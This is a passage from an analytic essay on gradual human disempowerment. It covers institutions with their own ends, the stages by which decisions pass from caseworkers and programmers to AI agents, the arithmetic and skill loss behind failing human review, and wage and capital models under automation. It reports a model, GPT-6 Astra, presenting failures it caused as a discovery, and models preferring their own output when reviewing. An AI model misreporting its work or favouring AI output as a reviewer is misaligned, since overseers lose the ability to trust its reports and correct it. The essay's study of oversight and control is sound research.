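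The reply shows that companies aren't superintelligent, but Maly and Stross's argument doesn't require them to be. A slow and rather stupid organisation can still get its way if the people who ought to stop it are slower or work for it. Arbital's best answer is that every company has to deal with other companies, governments, trading partners and public opinion, all of which consist of people who are at least as clever and think at the same speed. So whether people can still correct companies depends mostly on how well those checks work.

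### What profit measures

Economists would question whether profit is such an alien goal. Suppose a baker spends £2 on flour, rent and wages to make a loaf, and sells it for £3. She has taken things that other people would have paid about £2 for and turned them into something that a customer values at £3 or more. Profit is normally a sign that a business has served its buyers in this way, and a loss is a sign of waste. (Stross's word is "revenue", but a company could bring in plenty of revenue while losing money, by selling ten-pound notes for nine pounds.) Contrary to what people often claim, American law doesn't force companies to maximise profit, and courts leave directors a lot of discretion.

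Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017) applies this reasoning to Facebook. Chiang had asked why Facebook didn't sell an ad-free version, and concluded that its real purpose was to show ads. The economist argues that users wouldn't pay as much as advertisers do, probably because the ads don't bother them much. On this account, the company is balancing what its users and advertisers want. Facebook's owner started selling an ad-free version in Europe in 2023, but only after courts and regulators there had restricted how it could use personal data.

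Profit is a misleading signal when a business harms people who aren't its customers. If a factory makes £1 million a year and its waste costs fishermen downstream £3 million, the owners see a profit while everyone taken together is £2 million worse off. Profit also misleads when some people have much more money than others, because it depends on how much people can pay. Eflornithine treats sleeping sickness, which mostly affects poor people in rural Africa. Its manufacturer stopped making it for them in the 1990s because it wasn't profitable, while other companies were developing the same drug into a cream for women's facial hair.

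Profit also doesn't reflect harm to anyone whose interests the law ignores. A slave-owner's accounts recorded what he paid for food and chains, but not the harm slavery did to the slaves. Most farm animals are in a similar position today. Yet when governments abolished slavery, employers paid wages and still made profits. This suggests that what a company must do to make a profit depends on what the law forbids, taxes and protects, so people can change what companies pursue by changing the law.

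That defence works only if companies can't write the law themselves, and Chiang and the economist disagree on this point. Chiang thought that Google, Facebook and Amazon escaped antitrust scrutiny because they didn't raise prices. Digitopoly replied that Google and Facebook were clearly monopolies in their main markets, and that scrutiny was forcing them to restrain themselves. In 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, so Google hadn't escaped scrutiny, though scrutiny evidently hadn't restrained it enough.

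### Ends that fit the means

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, writing from the 1950s onwards, blamed technology more than companies. He used the word "technique" for every method that people adopt because it is efficient, including machines, bureaucracy, advertising and ways of training teachers. According to *Technique and Control*, a book about his work, he thought technique had become self-perpetuating because each success creates problems that seem to need more technique. Cars, for example, brought pollution and traffic jams, which engineers then had to solve. People still make the decisions, but Ellul thought this hardly counted as choosing, because they compare the methods and take the most efficient one, which a machine could do.

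In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner suggests asking *what* governs a society as well as *who* does, because an advanced technological society may have requirements that settle most decisions, whoever holds office. He argues that large technical systems often lead to reverse adaptation, which he defines as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means", even though people like to think that they decide what they want and then look for a tool.

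American college entrance tests were one of his examples. Because computers scored the tests, the questions were multiple choice, so pupils spent much of their last year practising them. Teachers told officials at the testing organisation that schools would stop valuing writing if the test didn't require it, though nobody had decided that writing didn't matter.

Winner thinks something similar happens on a much larger scale. The managers of a big system, such as an electricity network or an aerospace programme, have to plan years ahead, which requires steady supplies, steady demand and predictable rules. Customers and voters might change their minds, so the managers try to manage them as well. They replace bargaining with long contracts or buy up their suppliers. They influence their regulators, and they advertise to create demand for what they can already produce. When a system has achieved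 its purpose, its managers look for another. After landing people on the Moon, NASA proposed a space shuttle, trips to Mars and colonies among the asteroids, and Winner noticed that the underlying argument was always that the country mustn't break up the team. Managers may also announce a crisis that only expansion can solve. In the 1970s, power companies spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning that electricity was running short.

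In Winner's comparison, a driver is still at the wheel, but the car doesn't respond as the driver expects. He doesn't say that machines have wills, or that this always happens. He mentions a possible test: working out how much of the US federal budget goes to purposes that people chose and how much to purposes that existing systems needed. He didn't carry it out, so his book gives many examples but doesn't show how typical they are.

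The NASA example is easy to explain without attributing any purpose to the system. Engineers wanted to keep their jobs, and politicians wanted federal money in Houston. But new administrators and new politicians kept making the same case, so NASA passes the replacement test from the start of this section. NASA still did not get its way. The government cancelled the last planned Moon landings, and NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975.

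### Is technology's path fixed?

Historians and sociologists have mostly objected that Ellul leaves out the people who wanted the technology. Elizabeth Eisenstein's history of early printing, which *Technique and Control* sets against him, describes printers using the press to make money, churches using it to win converts and states using it to extend their reach. The US military paid for one of the first electronic computers because it needed artillery calculations. Winner himself cites the economist Jacob Schmookler, who found that over many decades market demand had strongly influenced which inventions appeared. Sociologists often cite the bicycle. The high-wheeled model suited daring young men, and manufacturers moved to the low "safety" design partly because women and older men wanted a bicycle they were less likely to fall off.

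Ellul also expected technique to bring everything under the control of one central state. Winner thinks he was wrong about this too. Research on organisations has found that lower units often use the information they hold for their own purposes, even when the hierarchy is strict on paper.

These objections are good, but they are weaker evidence than they seem that people in general control technology. Apart from the cyclists, the groups that shaped the technologies were mostly armies, churches, states and businesses, so someone who believes that institutions have ends of their own could accept all of these cases.

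Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a newer and blunter form of determinism in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and they compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever is in its way. They point out that inventors keep making the same discoveries independently. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, but when they met, both had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues think people can delay a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, but not give it up. They don't count nuclear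 power or human cloning as counterexamples, because nuclear power had substitutes and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, even though wheelbarrows would have been useful. Governments also subsidised renewable energy long before it could compete with coal, and now it can. His main complaint is that the theory can't be proved wrong, because whenever people give up a technology, a determinist can say that its advantage wasn't decisive. This is a fair criticism of how Barnett and colleagues treat the past, although they make one testable prediction, that AI able to replace human workers entirely will arrive whatever anyone decides.

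Even if the prediction is right, it wouldn't settle who controls the future, because people can use the same technology in very different ways. The Aztecs and the Spanish had similar cities and armies but very different gods and laws. Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as evidence that people can't resist a decisive technology. Many states did build or seek them, but no state has used one in war since 1945.

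### Slow correction

It is reasonable to say that institutions have ends of their own in the modest sense used here, but Stross's own examples refute the claim that people can't correct them. In the 1930s, brakes on all four wheels were an optional extra on a car, and in the 1950s seat belts still weren't standard. Governments later made manufacturers build safer cars. They also banned leaded petrol, but slowly. Companies began selling it in 1923, when doctors were already worried about it. The United States banned it for ordinary road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The evidence best supports the claim that people can correct institutions but often take decades to do it.

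Which version is true matters if companies and governments replace their staff with AI. If people had already lost the power to correct institutions, automation might make life better or worse, but it wouldn't take control away from them, and trying to keep control would be a waste of effort.

If institutions have ends of their own, automation could make them pursue those ends much more effectively. At present they are limited by human staff, who can be lazy, kind, afraid of prison or loyal to their friends. Arbital's reply is the best rebuttal of the corporation-as-AI argument, but every limit it describes exists because companies run on human brains, so the reply will weaken as companies automate. AI systems can think faster than people, run as many cooperating copies, and help to redesign themselves. They might also refuse bad orders, perhaps more reliably than people do, but only if someone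 builds them that way. Profit reflects how well a company serves whoever has money to spend, so it may become a worse signal of service to people if AI-run companies do more of the spending.

Slow correction becomes more dangerous for a simpler reason. Let L be the number of years that people take to notice a harm and change the rules, and let s be how many times faster companies change than they do today. Before the correction arrives, companies will go through

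L × s

years' worth of change at today's pace. The Uber ruling took eight years. If AI made companies change ten times as fast and courts stayed as they are, a similar ruling would come after the equivalent of 80 years. By then the taxi firms it was meant to protect would be long gone, and there might be nothing to go back to. Regulators could make L smaller by using AI themselves, but people would then depend on AI systems to tell them what other AI systems were doing.

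## How decisions pass from people to AI systems

A regulator that uses AI to keep up with AI-run companies will probably hand its decisions over to the AI in four stages. For most of that time, its staff will still sign everything.

An office that decides who gets a disability benefit might hand its decisions to an AI system in four stages. At first, a caseworker reads each application and forms an opinion before asking the system for *advice*, which she can easily ignore because she has already done the work. Next, the system *drafts* the decision and she edits it. She now sees its conclusion before forming her own, and has to write a new decision if she disagrees. Then the system prepares the payment or the refusal letter and waits for her *approval*. Approving takes a few seconds, while objecting takes half an hour and annoys a manager who wants the queue to shrink. Finally, the system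 *acts alone*, and she hears about a case only if somebody complains.

At this last stage, the system's decisions no longer need the caseworker's approval and stand unless she intervenes, so she has to find out that something is wrong before she can correct it. This is the biggest formal change, but she may have lost most of her influence earlier, because someone who approves nearly everything changes very few outcomes, and her record of approvals is then the best argument for removing her from the process.

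### How much people already delegate

Programmers are already well into these stages. Many use AI agents, which are AI systems with tools for taking actions such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's own programming agent, Claude Code, which by default asks for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Anthropic's engineers report that when the agent does ask, users accept 93% of the prompts. This may be because the agent is nearly always right or because users have stopped reading the prompts. The programmer Simon Willison thinks users do tire of the prompts, and he prefers an automatic check to asking people to click "OK" every few steps, although he points out that the check would still have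 failed in 11% of cases.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic concludes that they have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it technical context it lacked. But this approach works only if someone is watching, and by January 2026 one run in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes the previous autumn. The typical run still took about 45 seconds.

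Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, but this share was 87% for the simplest tasks and only 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. So people seem to check less where mistakes are probably harder to find. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work afterwards.

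The companies that build AI delegate even more. Google said in April 2025 that AI suggestions accounted for well over 30% of its new code. That October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the figure at his company was about 90%, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. These figures are a better measure of how much code AI writes than of how many decisions it makes. An engineer who specifies what a program should do and tests whether it does so still makes the important decisions even if AI writes all the code, though she makes fewer of them if another AI system writes the tests.

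No permission prompt appears when people let an AI system make a personal decision. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the rest on their potential to disempower the user. Its grades were within one severity level of human graders' over 95% of the time. The potential was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software. Some users asked for complete messages to send to a partner, including the emojis and how many hours to wait, then sent them and came back for the next one. A few regretted it afterwards, saying things like "it wasn't me".

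Signs of actual harm were much rarer. In 0.048% of conversations users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to go back and tell it. If there were 100 million conversations a day, the 0.076% with severe potential for distorted beliefs would amount to 76,000. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of user who gives ratings may also have changed.

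These users delegated without being pressed to. Most of those who handed over moral judgments or personal decisions had asked for a verdict or a script, and few objected to what they got. People can therefore give up decisions to an AI system that isn't manipulating them and may be no better than they are at the task. Mistakes in something like a break-up message are also less likely to be caught than mistakes in a program, which eventually crashes.

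### When people judge worse

People may give up a decision because an AI system decides better or because it decides faster. AI Impacts treats these as separate arguments, and the two problems need different remedies. A compulsory delay helps people who are too slow, but it does little for people whose judgment is worse than the system's.

AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* uses Henry VI, who became king of England as a baby, to illustrate the problem of having worse judgment than AI systems. A child monarch has official power, but his advisers understand the kingdom so much better that he can hardly use it in his own interest. He will probably make things worse if he overrules them, but if he always follows them, they rule. People with very capable AI advisers could end up in a similar position. Theirs would be harder in one respect, because a child king grows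 up and his advisers don't get cleverer every year.

People often control experts whose skills they can't match. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can compare hospitals' survival rates, and hospitals that want patients have to keep those rates up. People could choose among AI systems in the same way. This works well when results come quickly and are easy to measure, but badly for decisions whose results take decades, such as how to write a constitution or what to teach children, and those decisions matter most for the long-run future. On such questions, users can choose only the advice that sounds best. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, which is a bad sign for that kind of competition.

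People could also keep the choice of ends and delegate only the means. An AI system might predict the effects of a tax better than any minister without knowing better than voters what they want from it. This is a good division of labour, but it's hard to maintain. A benefit office, for example, has to decide how much doubt to allow an applicant whose medical records are missing, which is a choice between generosity and thrift. Because that choice comes up in thousands of cases, whoever decides them largely sets the policy.

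### When people are too slow

According to the argument from speed, people need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, so if events move fast enough, their choices become little better than random. AI Impacts illustrates this with the video game Tetris, in which blocks fall faster and faster until even a good player starts putting them in the wrong places.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* lists four things that could speed up: work that AI systems take over, development of new AI systems, invention of other technologies such as weapons, and social change. Only the first requires anyone to delegate decisions. The other three could overwhelm a government that had delegated none, which would give it a strong reason to start.

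Software security may already offer an example. Linford (2026), in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck*, reports that bank executives and the US National Security Agency privately told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused outages. As AI finds more flaws, people more often have to choose between leaving a flaw open and installing a fix that hasn't been properly tested. People were still making these decisions, but the outages show that rushing made them worse.

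AI Impacts also replies that AI may not speed up progress more than other technologies have, and that it should help people detect and respond to problems faster too. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* describes research that found AI improving across many workplace tasks without sudden shocks, which gives companies and workers time to prepare. This gives some reassurance to a firm planning its next few years, but steady progress can still outpace a parliament that takes ten years to pass a law.

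People can also slow automated systems down. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour, and automated trading made the fall worse. A futures exchange's software stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. No person could have ordered the halt in time, but people had decided in advance when trading should stop. Regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. The halt worked because every trader on the exchange had to obey it. But a country that paused its own AI systems while its rivals kept theirs running would be in the multipolar trap again.

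### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the benefit office has fifty reviewers, and each can properly check 40 decisions a day, or one every twelve minutes of an eight-hour day. Together they check

50 × 40 = 2,000 decisions a day.

If the AI system makes 2,000 decisions a day, people check all of them. If that number doubles every year while the staff stays the same, the share they check after *n* years is

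2,000 / (2,000 × 2ⁿ) = 1/2ⁿ.

After five years the system makes 64,000 decisions a day, and people check one in 32. To keep checking every decision, the office would need 1,600 reviewers, or each of its fifty reviewers would have to check 1,280 decisions a day, at 22.5 seconds each.

The same problem would be much worse worldwide. The research group Epoch AI estimates an upper bound of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If each agent made 100 decisions a day that deserved a check, checking them at the office's pace would take 5 billion people, more than the world's workforce.

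Checking 3% of decisions can be enough to keep control. Suppose 1% of the office's decisions are wrong and the reviewers check 2,000 at random each day. They will find about 20 wrong ones, and on 95% of days their estimate of the error rate will fall between roughly 0.6% and 1.4%. This precision depends almost entirely on the number of decisions they check, not the share, so it would be about the same if the system made 64 million decisions. The reviewers can tell whether the system is getting worse, look for the cause and reopen the cases it affected. They miss about 620 other errors a day, but the office can still pay people what it owes them.

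Sampling gives much less control when one error can do lasting damage. If the system makes one disastrous decision a day, the reviewers have a 1 in 32 chance of checking each one, and it takes 22 days before they have an even chance of having checked at least one. Correcting a wrongly refused payment can usually wait that long. But if the system controls the gates of a dam, people will learn of the problem from the first disaster, before the reviewers find it. People need to check every decision of this kind beforehand or build in a delay during which someone can reverse it.

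Reviewers also have to recognise errors. If they notice nine out of ten, they will report an error rate of 0.9% when the true rate is 1%. If they then lose practice and notice only half, they will report 0.5%, and the AI system will appear to make far fewer mistakes even though only the reviewers have changed. Managers who trust the reported rate will probably cut the number of reviewers. The office can avoid this by slipping in cases it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans.

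### Whether people keep the skill to check

The best-known medical evidence of skill loss comes from four centres in Poland. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on 19 experienced doctors who had started using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study compared their examinations *without* AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study didn't assign AI at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain part of the fall. Still, a drop of a fifth within months is worrying in doctors this experienced.

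Beginners who rely on AI may never learn to check its work. In a randomised trial published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill that reviewers need. The AI users weren't significantly faster. Some of them did well, mainly those who asked the assistant for explanations. This suggests that how people use AI affects what they learn, but the quiz came straight after a short task, so the trial didn't measure what either group would remember a year later.

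People can lose a skill without losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if people needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on that judgment. By this standard, most lost skills are harmless, but losing the ability to tell whether an AI system is wrong is disempowering. People can also sometimes recover a lost skill. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly for fear of attacks on GPS. This was easy because there were still textbooks and people who could teach from them.

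Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models a case in which people's capacity to make decisions is hard to recover. Institutions bypass human deliberation because they see it as slow and expensive. Their staff then get less practice and become slower and less useful, so the institutions bypass them more. In the simulations, human capacity falls below the level from which it can realistically recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if there are formal ways to contest decisions. These figures have little value as a forecast because they follow from the feedback loop that Sahoo built into the model. The proposed remedy, which is more useful, is to require human deliberation for some important decisions even where AI does it better, since people lose the ability if they never use it. Airlines follow similar reasoning when they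 make pilots practise flying by hand.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

If people can't review every decision, AI systems could review each other's. A good AI reviewer would cover the 97% of decisions that nobody at the benefit office has time to read. How much this helps depends on how well AI systems judge messy tasks that have no known correct answer.

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do its own staff's work. In the round it published in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standard that Epoch expects of employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A person who handed in such work would have had to revise it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra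 ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models.

A second round in November tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

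That last result matters most for AI reviewers. A reviewer that favours AI work over better human work would approve the worse draft, and would be just as likely to do so even after tens of thousands of decisions. Using a different company's model as the reviewer might reduce the bias, but models trained on similar data may have similar biases.

The results are good evidence that AI systems can't yet replace Epoch's researchers, but weaker evidence that people will keep making decisions themselves. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in under a month. Epoch also removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. If researchers remove tasks from a test once AI can do them, AI will keep failing at the rest. And many employers will accept work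 below Epoch's standard if it costs almost nothing.

### Software that outperforms its owners

AI Impacts objects that spreadsheets add faster than any accountant and good chess programs beat any grandmaster, yet neither kind of software has taken power from anyone. This objection is mostly right about the past, and it shows that counting decisions is a poor way to measure control. A route planner chooses every turning on a long drive, but the driver is still in control because they decide where to go.

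But that depends on the driver choosing the destination and noticing if the car ends up somewhere else. Spreadsheets and chess programs are similar, because people set the problem and can easily tell whether the result is any good. A general-purpose AI agent can also help decide which problems are worth solving and then report on whether it solved them. Someone who relies on it for both is more like a passenger than a driver. So the objection works well against the claim that superior software always disempowers its owners, but it gives little reason to expect people to stay in control of systems that also choose the problems and check the results.

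Even ordinary software has sometimes done serious harm when people stopped checking it. From 1999 the British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, which wrongly showed money missing from local branches. English courts presumed that computers worked properly unless someone produced evidence that they didn't, which branch managers had no access to. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data. The accused lost almost all their power, even though the Post Office's executives kept theirs. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024, after years of work by campaigners, journalists, accountants and judges who didn't need Horizon to do their jobs. They would have found it much harder to expose the errors if the Post Office, the courts and the newspapers had all relied on the same system to determine what was true.

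## What automation does to human economic power

People who have handed most decisions to AI systems can still influence the economy if companies need their work or want their money, or if they own part of those companies. A nurse with a pension has all three sources of influence. As a worker, she can move to a better hospital, go on strike or refuse to falsify a record. As a buyer, she helps determine what shops stock. As an owner, she has a tiny claim on thousands of companies, and the managers of her pension fund can vote to replace those companies' directors.

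Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that most consumers get their money from working. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply than people, workers would lose their influence as buyers soon after losing their jobs. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays out 60 of that in wages. After automation it produces 1,000 and pays out 80 in wages. Workers can buy a third more than before, but their spending accounts for at most 8% of output, down from 60%. Owners receive the other 920. Whether people still controlled the economy would then depend almost entirely on who the owners were and how much control they had over what they owned.

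### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task people can. They break all work into small tasks and rank these by how much computing power a machine would need for each. At any time, machines can do every task below some level of difficulty, and only people can do the rest. Total output is

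Y = A [ ∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i) ]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here y(i) is how much of task *i* gets done, Φ(i) is the share of tasks no harder than *i*, and the integral adds up all the tasks. A is general productivity, and σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh assume σ is below 1, which means tasks substitute poorly for each other. For example, a restaurant with ten cooks and no waiters can't serve many dinners.

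The equation becomes much simpler with σ = 0.5, the value in their simulations. Let K be the number of machines, L the number of workers and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. As long as workers are scarcer than machines,

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L].

In a competitive economy, the wage equals what one more worker would add to output, which is (1 − Φ)²Y²/(AL²). With A = 1 and four machines for every worker, the results per worker are:

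| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 30% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 96% |
| 55% | 3.6 | 2.6 | 73% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

Automation raises wages by putting plentiful machines to work on more tasks, which increases output and makes the tasks that only people can do more valuable. But it also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks, so that each extra worker adds less. On balance, wages rise until machines do about 55% of tasks, and then they fall. At 80%, there are as many workers on each remaining task as machines on each automated one. An extra worker is then worth no more than an extra machine, and wages are more than 60% below their peak, even though a fifth of all tasks still require people.

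The last two rows have the same wages and labour share, but workers have far more bargaining power with 80% of tasks automated than with 100%. If every worker went on strike at 80%, output would fall to zero, because a fifth of the tasks would not get done and the other tasks can't make up for them. At 100%, output would fall from 5 to 4. Wages reflect the value of one more worker, which can be low even when the economy can't function without workers. But workers would have to strike together to use that power, and badly paid people with few savings find it hard to strike for long.

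The table keeps the number of machines fixed. In practice, investors build more machines as automation becomes profitable, which makes workers scarce again, so wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages and output keep growing at about 2% a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but machines still can't do some tasks, and wages start to recover around the ninth year as machines accumulate.

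These dates are illustrations because they depend on the numbers Korinek and Suh chose. More generally, wages in their model can rise for ever only if enough tasks always remain for people. Society could choose to reserve such tasks, for example by insisting on human priests and judges. But when Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can make more of, such as minerals, wages eventually fall to what a machine earns, even if some tasks are always left for people.

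### Models in which wages hold up

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is more optimistic about wages. Restrepo distinguishes work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, from work that people value but growth can do without, such as crafts and perhaps hospitality. In his model, AI eventually does all of the first kind of work, either alone or alongside people, and may leave some of the second kind to people alone. Either way, nobody can earn more than it would cost to have computers do the same work. If the computing power needed to replace a plumber costs $60,000 a year, the plumber can earn at most $60,000, however rich everyone else becomes.

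Restrepo shows that total wages would nevertheless be at least as high as in an economy without AI. If they weren't, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. This fits the table above, in which the wage ends where it started but far below its peak. As Restrepo acknowledges, the argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, because people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy. The argument also applies only to total wages, so some workers could still lose a great deal.

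Labour's share of income goes to zero in Restrepo's model, even though wages don't. He cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion brains would then provide one part in 10²⁶ of all computation. He notes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, whereas in his AGI economy nobody would miss them. People could therefore be better paid than ever and still have no bargaining power.

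Workers fare better in two other models. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), at least one essential physical task stays impossible for machines, and people keep a fixed share of income however much computing power there is. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises wages but lowers the labour share, because output grows faster than pay. Wages fall in that model if AI becomes a perfect substitute for workers. Both results assume that people will be hard to replace, which is the point in dispute. They are plausible if robots remain clumsy or AI mostly helps people do their jobs.

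People might also pay for human work *because* a human does it. The economist Philip Trammell examines this possibility in an essay for the research group Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a person's wellbeing from K machine-made goods and L human performances is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

This person can get up to ten units of wellbeing from machine-made goods but at most one from performances, so they don't care much about performances. Yet if the quantity of performances (L) stays at 1 while the quantity of machine-made goods (K) grows, the share of spending that goes to performers rises from 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and almost 99% when K is 10, because someone who already has plenty of machine-made goods would rather have another performance than more goods.

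Trammell doubts that this will happen, because people keep inventing new things to want. Coca-Cola's original drink made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth now. People also have limited time, so spending an evening at a concert means missing whatever impressive entertainment machines can produce. His doubts are convincing, though nobody has evidence about tastes in a world that rich. Even if he is wrong, a high labour share of this kind would not give workers much power over the economy, since power stations would keep running even if every musician went on strike.

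### Would today's fortunes last?

If work gives people little power, they will need to rely on what they own. In a simple model of wealth, anyone who owns 1% of the world's resources and reinvests all the income will own 1% forever. But Christiano pointed out in 2014 that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the world today. He argued that this is because people are the most valuable resource, and nobody can control the next generation of them. Someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of the world's income, because most income goes to wages. Governments tax some of that, and when the owner dies, heirs and managers with somewhat different aims take over.

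Christiano argued that AI could remove all these obstacles. Owners of capital would receive nearly all income. They could build AI workers with whatever values they chose, and an AI manager could pursue the same aims indefinitely. Taxes might still redistribute wealth, but if AI systems gained the vote, owners of many systems would have many votes. The distribution of wealth shortly after human-level AI arrives could therefore last for a very long time. Christiano considered this plausible but far from certain, and added that much of the wealth might end up serving machines with values unlike ours.

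Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), ask who would own everything. Today, inequality from accumulating capital partly corrects itself, because once every worker has a hammer, another hammer is worth little, and workers become more valuable to whoever owns the hammers. That correction disappears if robots can use the hammers. Income would then go to those who started out rich, saved the most and took the right amount of risk. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and in 2022, 42% owned no shares. Many of the others own little besides a house, which would be nearly useless for producing robots or computing power. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to give underused workers better equipment.

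So even if humans kept all the wealth, most people might direct hardly any of it. Those people would have lost control, though Bales would still count the owners' power as human influence.

### Aristocrats and pensioners

Millidge argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that people would lose their share of wealth even as a group. His main example is the landowning aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. It lost its dominance within one or two centuries, in some countries peacefully.

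Millidge gives several reasons. Factories replaced land as the most productive kind of capital, and skill at running estates did little to help landowners choose which factories to invest in. They couldn't invest in every new business, and even today no fund holds a share of every start-up. They also couldn't charge industrialists the full value of a site, because they didn't know what a factory there would earn. The industrialists kept the difference and reinvested it. Shareholders also usually know much less about a company than its managers do, and this gap would widen if the managers were AI systems that thought faster and understood more.

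Millidge adds that small losses compound. If people lose 1% of their share in each round of investment, they have 0.99ⁿ of it left after *n* rounds, so they lose half in 69 rounds. At 10% a round, they lose half in seven. He thinks the actual losses would be well above 1%, because newcomers capture a large part of the value in any growing industry.

But newcomers have always been people. An industrialist kept his profits because the law recognised him as their owner, whereas the profits of an AI-run firm belong to its shareholders. One reply to Millidge's essay similarly argues that if people's AI systems were loyal and as capable as any others, people would be like aristocrats whose factory managers and workers were all devoted to making them richer. Other readers dispute Millidge's history because the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. That average leaves out many families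 who lost everything, and even the example of a rich heir with no say in government supports his argument, since he expects most people to live much better than they do now while their share of the economy shrinks.

Retired people are a more reassuring precedent. They do no paid work, many don't know which companies their pension funds own, and younger people could easily overpower them. Yet Americans aged 70 and over own roughly 30% of the country's household wealth, and they can live on it because courts protect their property along with everyone else's. AI systems that traded with each other would probably need property rights too, and might avoid seizing people's property because doing so would weaken those rights.

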